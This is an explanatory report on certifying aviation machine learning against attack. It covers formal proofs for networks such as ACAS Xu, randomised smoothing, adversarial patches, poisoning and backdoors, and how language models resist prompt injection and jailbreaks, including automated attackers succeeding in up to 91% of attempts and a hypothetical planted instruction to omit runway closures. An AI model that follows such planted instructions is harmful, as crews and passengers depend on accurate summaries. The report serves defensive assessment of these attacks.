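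EASA also reported that its current AI proposal did not cover cybersecurity, although it had written the proposal in response to the part of the AI Act that includes resistance to attack. The agency was considering how to adapt the security material for ML, especially the work on training data.

Collins reached an agreement with the FAA on its cruise-level network, so the association's warning that authorities could not certify ML without security guidance seems too strong for minor functions. The lack of guidance matters more at level C, the highest level the new standard covers on aircraft, because ED-203A also applies to attacks of that severity. An applicant at that level would have standards for training the network and for protecting the software around it, but would have to agree with the authority on how to test the network itself against attack.

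The new security report may not fill this gap quickly. The joint committee published its original statement of concerns about ML in April 2021, and the current target date for the resulting standard is more than five and a half years later. If security guidance takes as long to follow the new report, applicants will get it in about 2032, though the committee may move faster now that it has a framework to build on.

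## How much resistance to attack can be shown for a vision or control network?

An applicant can show resistance to attack by testing or by proof. In testing, people or programs search for an input that misleads the network. Any such input is a real weakness, but a search that finds none may have missed one. A proof shows mathematically that no input in a stated set misleads the network. Engineers can now prove useful properties of a small control network over wide ranges of its inputs. For networks that read camera images, the proofs mostly cover changes to the image far smaller than an attacker could make.

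Testing alone has a poor record of showing that a network can resist attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that many defences seemed to work until others broke them with stronger attacks. A fair test has to include adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Cohen and colleagues considered adversarial training, which adds misleading inputs to the training data, the most successful of the defences that rest on testing. A developer who uses it can still say only that the attacks tested had failed.

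### Proofs for a collision-avoidance network

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Researchers work with a prototype set of 45 small networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network receives five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a left turn or "clear of conflict".

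Because the network has only five inputs, an engineer can ask whether a property holds in every situation of a certain kind. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Testing can't settle this, because trying 100 values of each input would take ten billion tests and still not show for certain what the network does in the situations in between.

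A network with 300 units that can each be on or off has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presents a program that avoids examining most of them. It leaves each unit undecided for as long as possible and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to, a technique that *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls lazy splitting. The program could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Checking some ACAS Xu properties took seconds and others took days, and a few runs never finished.

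A later research project, MLEAP, ran a newer tool, nnenum, on ten ACAS Xu properties. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project for EASA, and the conclusions are theirs, not the agency's. According to the final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), seven properties held for all the networks concerned. For the other three, the tool found counterexamples, specific situations in which a network violates the property. Testing might also have found these counterexamples, but no amount of it could have proved that the other seven properties hold. The tool does not show how much of the input range is unsafe, so engineers still don't know exactly when a backup system would have to take over.

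An attacker can't defeat the seven proofs with a cleverly chosen input, because the proofs cover every input in the stated ranges. But the attacker may not need to, because transmitting a false position for the other aircraft can lead the network to give correct advice for a situation that doesn't exist.

### From five numbers to a camera image

A network that reads camera images has thousands or millions of inputs instead of five, and is much larger. Most current tools handle this by calculating limits on each unit's output and carrying those limits forward from layer to layer. This is much faster than examining every combination of units, but the limits can be too wide.

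For example, a network might copy an input *x* between 0 and 1 into two units and subtract the second unit from the first, so the output is always 0. A tool that tracks each unit separately calculates only that both lie between 0 and 1, and therefore that the output lies between −1 and 1. It can't prove that the output stays below 0.6, although this is true. The tool can then split the input range in half. Whether *x* is between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, the calculated output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which proves the requirement for every input.

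The best tools track how units depend on each other and use graphics processors to work through many such splits at once. Researchers compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP, whose organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven took part in 2026.

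*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that range from ACAS Xu to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But network size is a poor guide to what a tool can prove, because some of the VGG16 tasks allow only one pixel to change. Other tasks use a smaller network or a tiny change. The competition's object detector reads images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a task about camera movement covers shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

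One set of tasks indicates the current limits. Its developers trained image classifiers specifically to make proofs easier, then ran the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test pictures per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. A pixel has three colour values, each a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255.

| Picture set and network | Allowed change to each value | Correct on unchanged pictures | Correct and proved within the limit | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
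|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. The network that resists changes of eight steps gets 43% of unchanged pictures wrong, so a developer who wanted this resistance would have to accept many ordinary errors. The wider network is slightly more accurate than the standard one at two steps, but the tool could prove less about it.

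A certifier also has to consider whether the tool is correct. MLEAP used nnenum for ACAS Xu, and in the 2026 competition the organisers counted 58 nnenum answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main ranking, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The ACAS Xu results may still be correct, but an applicant should probably confirm an important proof with a second tool. The organisers want each tool to eventually write out its proof so that another program can check it.

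Rounding is a further problem because many tools are designed as if computers did exact arithmetic. Real computers round, so an input very close to the limit may cause a wrong output on one computer but not on another. For this reason, the organisers fixed the software version they use to check counterexamples. An applicant would have to show that a proof still holds for the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer.

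### What MLEAP found on a real aviation network

MLEAP also tried formal proof on a network that detects dents and other damage in pictures of aircraft. The network is a version of YOLOv5, a common object detector, with more than 21 million parameters. In 48 pictures, the testers allowed small changes in and around each detection. They proved that all the detections, including the incorrect ones, stayed the same when each pixel could change by about one brightness step. For larger changes, the calculated limits were too wide to be meaningful. Each analysis took about half an hour.

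To make these proofs practical, the testers also had to replace one of the network's mathematical functions with a simpler one and retrain the network. On a small test set, the new version's average precision, a common score for detectors, rose from 52% to 80% for one class of dent but fell from 67% to 15% for another. The proofs therefore apply to a network that is too inaccurate to use for the second class.

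For LM-13, EASA's objective on robustness in adverse conditions, the project tested the original network with blur, random noise and extra brightness, and its performance dropped sharply under all three. These can happen to any camera by accident, so the network had serious problems even without a deliberate attack.

In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that applicants can meet EASA's requirements on stability and robustness by combining methods. They consider formal methods suitable for checking that small changes to ordinary inputs don't change the answer, and statistical tests better suited to unusual conditions. They would accept expert judgement and field trials mainly for low-criticality functions. Most of the properties that engineers can prove are still local, meaning that they hold only near particular inputs. The advice is reasonable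 for accidental disturbances but helps less with attacks, because the inputs in statistical tests aren't chosen to defeat the network.

A 2023 project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, concluded that formal methods tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs.

### Runway pictures

Researchers working on vision-based landing share a public set of runway pictures called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). *LARD* (2023) introduced it, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) enlarged it and added a benchmark for comparing networks.

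*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) includes a runway network built for formal proof. A homography describes how a flat surface, such as a runway, changes shape in the image when the camera moves. The researchers shrank the LARD images to 32 by 32 pixels because current tools could not handle the full images. A camera image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 times as many pixels. Their network decides only whether a runway is visible, while a landing system also needs the runway's position. They also left out images in which the runway covers between 1 and 25 pixels.

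Proving a property of a whole landing is harder still, because each image depends on the aircraft's position, and its next position depends on the network's output. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) identify what was missing as a mathematical model that relates the aircraft's position to the image. They built an extended network that splits the question about the whole landing into several smaller ones that existing tools can answer.

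A taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses a similar idea. A second network draws the camera's picture from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The tool then handles four inputs instead of every pixel. But the proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw. If that network learned from ordinary taxiways, it is unlikely to draw a pattern that an attacker painted beside one.

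### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing gives proofs of resistance for networks of any size. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The system then gives the most common answer. Because the noise is much larger than an attacker's small change, the change tends to have little effect on that answer.

Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how much protection this gives. If *f* is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier *g* gives the answer

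*g*(*x*) = the class *c* for which P(*f*(*x* + *η*) = *c*) is largest,

where *η* is normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, added independently to every value in the picture. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the most common answer and *p*₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the picture with a length below

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the answer. To get the length of a change, square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the square root. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed number has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

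The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the observed probabilities. With two classes, this classifier separates them with a straight boundary, and the attacker pushes the picture directly towards it. A change of length *d* at worst lowers the probability of the right answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/*σ*). With *σ* = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0.99, this probability is still at least about 91% after a change of length 0.5, and at least about 63% after a change of length 1. At a length of about 1.16, the lower bound falls to 50%, and the right answer is no longer guaranteed.

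The formula gives the same radius: 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 3,145,728 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each value by 1.16/√3,145,728, which is about 0.17 of a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Changing all 7,500 values in a 50 by 50 pixel patch from one extreme to the other gives a length of √7,500, or about 87, which is far outside the guarantee. Even turning a single black pixel white is outside it, because that change has a length of √3, or about 1.73.

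Running more copies increases the radius only slowly. To be 95% confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.99, the developer needs about 300 noisy copies that all give the same answer. With three billion such copies, the developer could claim a *p*₁ of at least 0.999999999, but the radius would grow only to about 3. Even 300 copies per picture is a lot for an aircraft computer, since a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require 9,000 runs of the network every second.

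More noise increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Radius | Noise *σ* | Correct on unchanged pictures | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

They note that larger images can tolerate more noise before their objects become unrecognisable, so these results may understate what is possible with a good camera. But even with ten times as much noise as in the example and the same 0.99, the radius would be about 12, far below 87. Cohen and colleagues proved that no calculation can give a larger radius without further knowledge of the classifier. Later researchers have certified regions of other shapes, and some have proved further limits on the method, according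 to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

### Printed patches outside the laboratory

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a network misread the scene around it. Patches usually work well in simulation, where the attacker controls every pixel. Outside simulation, printing changes the colours, the light varies, and the camera sees the patch from different distances and angles.

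Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared how well adversarial patches work in simulation and outdoors. They attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial images, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about it. They tried three patch layouts, with one large poster on the car's roof, three long strips around the car, or two strips beside it. In simulation, the three strips did best, reducing the detector's confidence that it had found an object by an average of 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof poster did best, reducing confidence by 66% to 80%, which Woo and Lee attribute to its being consistently visible. Simulating different weather while designing the patches didn't reliably make them more effective.

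By contrast, in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) placed printed patches in a desert scene and found them "entirely ineffective" against overhead detectors. They suggested that people may be overstating the real threat.

The two results are compatible because the experiments used different patches, detectors and scenes. An engineer rating an attack could reasonably use the desert trial as evidence that a patch is hard to get right in the field, but not that patches don't work, since Woo and Lee's roof poster worked. Woo and Lee's results also mean that testers should print other patches besides the one that did best in simulation.

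*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes another physical attack on road vehicles, in which researchers stuck a translucent patch on a camera lens and a driving system then failed to detect a traffic sign. None of these experiments involved an aircraft's landing camera, so they can't show how often a pattern beside a runway would fool one. They also don't cover written instructions in the camera's view, which can mislead models that read text.

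### Detecting poisoned training data

The proofs above apply to a network that has already been trained, and they don't show whether somebody poisoned its training data. If a network has learned to ignore aircraft with a certain tail design, a tool may correctly prove that the network still answers "empty sky" after small changes to a picture of that tail.

*CBA* (2023) reports that researchers have carried out physical backdoor attacks on lane detection for self-driving cars. A backdoor makes a network behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in the scene. The researchers planted backdoors both with wrong labels in the training data and with correct labels.

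Checking labels can help against poisoning that relies on mislabeled pictures. If an attacker mislabels 100 pictures out of 100,000 and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random, the reviewer has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the mislabeled pictures. When the poisoned pictures have correct labels, the reviewer could look at one and correctly approve its label.

When MLEAP's testers analysed a network that classifies heartbeats, several of the recordings whose classification changed easily turned out to be mislabelled. Checking the labels of such recordings could reveal scattered errors, whether accidental or malicious. This may work less well against a labeller who consistently mislabels one tail design, because the network could learn that rule firmly.

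A developer could also remove suspicious data, retrain and see whether the behaviour changes. But in the heartbeat study, removing a single example sometimes changed performance on the test data by about 10%, so the behaviour may change noticeably even when the removed data was harmless. Retraining can also take a very long time. The project estimated that one training run for a large speech recogniser would take 2,000 days on its server.

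A developer can prove resistance to a small amount of poisoning by splitting the training data. Suppose the developer divides the pictures into 101 separate groups, trains one network on each group and lets the networks vote. If 80 vote "runway" and 21 vote "no runway", an attacker has to change at least 30 votes to reverse the result. Each poisoned picture can affect only one network, so 29 poisoned pictures cannot reverse that decision. The proof fails if the networks all start from the same poisoned pre-trained model, and it offers little protection against a malicious subcontractor who labels thousands of pictures. Each network also learns from only about 1% of the data, which would probably make it less accurate.

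### What a certifier may infer

A certifier can rely on a correct proof for exactly the changes it covers, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within them. Someone who paints a pattern beside the runway or taps the camera cable can easily exceed a limit of two brightness steps.

In principle, a proof could cover patches instead. A 50-by-50-pixel patch can occupy 950,625 positions in a 1,024-by-1,024 image. If each position took half an hour to analyse, as MLEAP's images did, one image would take 54 years on one computer. A thousand computers could finish in about three weeks, but MLEAP's tool failed on changes much smaller than a patch, so it would probably give no useful answer at most positions.

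A developer can make such a proof much easier by designing the system for it. For example, the system could cut the image into 32 vertical strips, each 32 pixels wide, and have a network vote on each strip separately. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most three strips. If 25 strips vote "runway" and seven vote "no runway", the patch can change the result to 22 against 10 at worst, whatever the attacker paints on it. However, a network given only a narrow strip will often miss the runway, and the vote doesn't give the runway's position. The same patch also covers more of the image as the aeroplane gets closer. Once it is 400 pixels wide, it can touch 14 strips and reverse the vote.

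An applicant should make a more specific claim than "the network resists attack". It could say that for 10,000 listed pictures, no change of up to two brightness steps per pixel value stops the network from detecting the runway. It could add that a test team with full access to the network failed to mislead it with printed patterns in 200 independent approaches. The first claim would rest on a proof, but only for those pictures and changes. The second is a test result, and by the 3/*n* rule it puts the success rate of such patterns below about 1.5%, provided that a real attacker does no better than the test team.

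## How much resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks can be shown for a language model?

For language models, the evidence of resistance to attack comes from testing, and a better attacker can quickly overturn a good test result. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September reports that an automated attacker got an older model, Claude Opus 5, to follow planted instructions in 2.68% of attempts. A version of the attacker that had trained for longer succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same tasks against the same, unchanged model.

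### One stream of text

The input to a cockpit assistant that summarises notices to pilots includes the developer's instructions, the notices and the pilot's question. The software joins them into one sequence and divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Any token in the sequence can influence each of those calculations.

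Developers often put markers around outside material and train the model to treat the text between them as information rather than instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in that text. But the markers are tokens too, like the text they enclose, so they can't stop the instruction from influencing the answer.

The assistant can't summarise the notices unless they influence its output, so a developer can't block all of that influence. The wording doesn't separate instructions from data either, because genuine notices are full of instructions. For example, the assistant has to pass "Runway 27 closed, use runway 09" on to the crew without acting on it. If someone plants an instruction for AI systems to leave out closures, the model has to recognise that this instruction is illegitimate.

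### Can developers remove the flaw?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that security engineers misjudge prompt injection because it looks like SQL injection, which they already know how to fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose an airline's parts website builds a database command by inserting whatever a mechanic types. Someone could type a command instead of a part number, and the database would run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command in advance and pass the part number separately. The database then treats whatever the user types as a part number, even if it looks like a command.

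A language model has no position reserved for data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore describes it as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its special privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model and may never fully remove prompt injection. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

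He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase them. If a planted sentence has 20 words and each has two possible substitutes, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of it. Many would be clumsy, but the attacker needs only one that the filter misses and the model follows.

A model may learn a boundary that nobody built into it, which is a fair objection to the strongest reading of the NCSC argument. A vision network, for example, has no built-in rule separating runways from roads, but training can teach it to tell them apart quite well. A learned distinction will still have errors, however, and an attacker will search for them, so resistance in practice depends on how rare they are and how hard they are to find.

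The most optimistic answer so far is The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when two extra safeguards were used. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

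The result doesn't contradict the NCSC argument. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model, particularly ordinary software that limits what the system can do. The zero was measured on Opus 5 with its safeguards, against the attacks in that test.

### What the published rates show

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in several settings. Each scenario is a task with hidden instructions in the material the model reads. For the first test, the table gives the chance of a successful attack within a set number of attempts. For the other tests, it gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

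| Test of Fable 5.1 | Source of the attacks | Attempts per scenario | Result without extra safeguards | Result with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks written by people | Up to 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
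| Same coding scenarios | Stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker | 200 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Using a web browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

The security company Gray Swan ran the first test, using a benchmark it created with the UK and US government AI institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked on many models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the other companies' models, with a 9.2% attack success rate after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is approximate because Gray Swan used the other companies' public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

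A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that it can give "a false sense of security". Enlarging the set can change the result. For Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. The rate was 4.8% in the September card, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The later test also let older models answer some of the requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

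The coding tests used adaptive attacks from Shade, a program that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newer ones. A stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as an older model, Claude Fable 5, under the original version (attack success rates of 2.68% and 9.70%), but did slightly worse under the stronger one (90.93% and 86.87%). A certifier who relied on the first result to choose between the two models might well have chosen the wrong one.

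All the successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's rate of 56.87% came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system sends a request to Opus 4.8 when a separate classifier flags it as possibly involving hacking. About 64% of requests in this test went to Opus 4.8, and roughly nine in ten of its answers followed the attacker's instructions. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

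The newer model's result is impressive, but the classifier controlled which requests reached it and may have diverted the most effective attacks. More importantly, an attacker interacts with the whole product. If a cockpit assistant passed difficult questions to an older model, the applicant would have to test that model and the handover as well.

Some models can reason in text before answering, which developers call thinking, and this setting also affects how often attacks succeed. Under the stronger attacker, turning thinking off raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 40.30%, but lowered it against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 84.94%. Anthropic also reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results as "without thinking", because a default setting had changed and the models had thinking turned on. In a certification project, such a mistake would mean the evidence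 came from a configuration other than the one the applicant wanted to install.

Other companies' models have also looked safer in some tests than in others. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark from long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. *FrontierBreach* describes it as the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but a successful attack is still evidence if others can reproduce it.

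These rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor in November 2026, about ten weeks after the September card (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### One attempt or many

A model that resists most single attacks can still fail often when an attacker tries repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

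If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, as in the repeated-attempt formula used earlier for a cockpit assistant, the rates would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The real rate rises more slowly, probably because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a share *s* of cases is vulnerable, with a chance *q* of success on each attempt, and the rest never fail. The chance of success within *k* attempts is then

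*s* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ).

With *s* = 63% and *q* = 7.5%, the formula gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, very close to the measured rates. Other explanations could fit these numbers too, and some of the apparently safe cases might fail under a different attack. But the example shows why an average can mislead, since a rate of 4.7% could mean either that every task is fairly hard to attack or that most tasks will fail if the attacker keeps trying.

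The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported test results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had a 78.6% chance of having succeeded, or 57.1% with safeguards. In the September tests, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable in coding tasks and resisted attacks well in screen tasks. The models and scenarios were different, but a conclusion in February that coding assistants were safe would not have held for the ones tested in September.

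Extra safeguards may reduce how often attacks succeed without fully protecting many more scenarios. In the stronger coding test of Fable 5.1, the safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36.

That is little help against an attacker who practises on a private copy of the assistant, but six more failed notices about a real airport could attract attention. David C recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs partly because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the failed attempts may reveal the attacker.

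### Testing the defences themselves

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including special prompts, extra training and separate detectors. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

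The original tests could have produced those low rates even if they were run honestly. A developer may correctly report that a defence stops a thousand known attacks, but the people who wrote those attacks had never seen the defence, and a real attacker may have studied it for weeks. Many early defences for image classifiers failed in the same way.

Developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic cites this study when it warns about fixed sets of attacks, and it plans to use the stronger Shade attacker as its main coding test. Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming material before the model acts on it, have a similar purpose to some of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated. The probes did much better in the September test, cutting the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

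A certifier would also need to know whether the attacker had trained against the probes. If it had trained only against the unprotected model, the 18.21% would be the result for an attacker with no earlier practice against the probes. Someone who could buy the complete product and practise on it might do considerably better.

### Jailbreaks

Developers' jailbreak tests mostly concern uses that would be dangerous in any setting. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, which also holds over longer sequences of actions, according to its system card. The company also runs separate classifiers, which may stop some of the requests that Astra does not refuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise covers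 jailbreaks for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm.

A developer may train a model on many thousands of examples of refusing to help hackers, but an airline's rule that a maintenance assistant must not suggest a certain shortcut may exist only as a sentence in the airline's instructions. The shortcut may even be correct procedure on another type of aircraft. A high refusal rate for hacking requests is therefore very weak evidence of how well the assistant will follow the airline's rule.

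People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

For the maintenance assistant, the applicant would have to define a jailbreak by whether the answer could lead to unsafe work, and count every such answer as a failure even if the same advice is publicly available. Public availability is relevant when the concern is whether a model gives someone dangerous knowledge they couldn't otherwise get. But if a mechanic skips an inspection because the assistant said it was fine, the aeroplane is no safer if the same bad advice was also on a public forum.

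### Instructions on signs

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, so an attacker can put instructions in its camera's view. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on systems that used such models to choose an emergency landing site for a drone, drive a car, track an object from the air and control a real robotic vehicle. The signs consistently worked better than the best earlier attacks in the comparison.

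Unlike a printed patch, which exploits an object detector's errors, a planted sign with words on it exploits the model's ability to read. Developers want the model to read text at different distances and in poor light, but each improvement may also help it read a planted sign.

The proofs available for image networks don't help much against instructions planted on a sign, because a legible sign changes the image far more than the proofs cover. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, could produce a unanimous wrong answer: if the words remain readable through the noise, the same instruction can mislead the model in every copy.

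A developer could train a drone to ignore all text, but an aeroplane taxiing at an airport needs to read runway numbers and taxiway signs. The model would have to distinguish official signs from a board that an attacker put up beside the fence. People can read the board too, which makes this attack easier to notice than an odd pattern, although a passer-by may not realise that a machine could act on it.

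### What test results can prove

None of these tests used a cockpit or air traffic assistant. The published rates mostly come from coding, office work and web browsing, and the vision experiments from drones and road vehicles. An assistant that only summarises notices has fewer ways to do damage than one that controls a whole computer, so attacks on it might succeed less often. The applicant would have to measure the rate on the finished assistant, with its actual instructions and safeguards.

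The applicant would also need a different way to recognise a successful attack. In the browser tests, a program checked whether the planted instruction had worked. An attack on a cockpit assistant may make it leave something out, and a summary that omits one runway closure can look normal. Testers could put known closures into the notices and check that each one appears in the summary.

Even a perfect score is only limited evidence of resistance. In the browser test with safeguards, all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 failed. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the attack success rate below about 0.27%. But each scenario had ten attempts, which probably resemble one another, so it's safer to count the 110 scenarios. That gives a limit of about 2.7% on the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed in a new scenario of the same kind. Both figures apply only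 to attacks like those in the test, which red-teamers had developed against an older model.

The uncertainty is also considerable when a few attacks succeed. On the Gray Swan benchmark, five of 7,124 single attempts against Fable 5.1 worked, or 0.07%. Even if every attempt was independent, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that somebody can make that configuration do the wrong thing. After that, an engineer can't claim that the attack needs more preparation than it took, however low the success rate was in earlier tests.

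Anthropic considers its adaptive tests deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk discovery with each attempt. That is reasonable for a private company's office assistant, but an aircraft assistant may be more exposed, because the manufacturer would sell the same version to many airlines and might keep it in service for years. If it also ran on a commercial model, an attacker could rent that model and practise on it without access to an aircraft.

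## Can the aircraft be protected from a component that can be manipulated?

If a manufacturer can't show that an ML component resists attack, it can instead try to show that the aircraft stays safe when the component gives a wrong output. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the main argument for this approach. Conventional assurance requires engineers to understand almost everything a critical component may do, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for ML. The alternative is to make the system's safety depend on the ML as little as possible.

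The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysing a model in isolation is not sufficient for safety-critical uses. Its example is a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and both wings to line the aeroplane up with the runway after touchdown.

### How run-time assurance works

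Run-time assurance uses simple components, which engineers can certify in the usual way, to supervise a complex one that they can't. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes the architecture. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones but says it may also suit crewed aircraft.

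Suppose a camera network steers a taxiing aeroplane, which must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. Around the network, the designer adds four parts:

1. An *input manager* checks the incoming data. It rejects impossible values and compares independent measurements with each other and with the ways an aeroplane can actually move.
2. A *safety monitor* continuously compares the aeroplane's position with a trigger threshold, which lies some way inside the 10-metre limit.
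3. A *switch* passes on commands from exactly one source, normally the network. If the aeroplane crosses the threshold, the monitor sets the switch to the backup.
4. A *recovery function*, the backup controller, brings the aeroplane back or keeps it safe. Here it could simply brake and steer gently towards the centre. Control may return to the network once the aeroplane is back inside the threshold.

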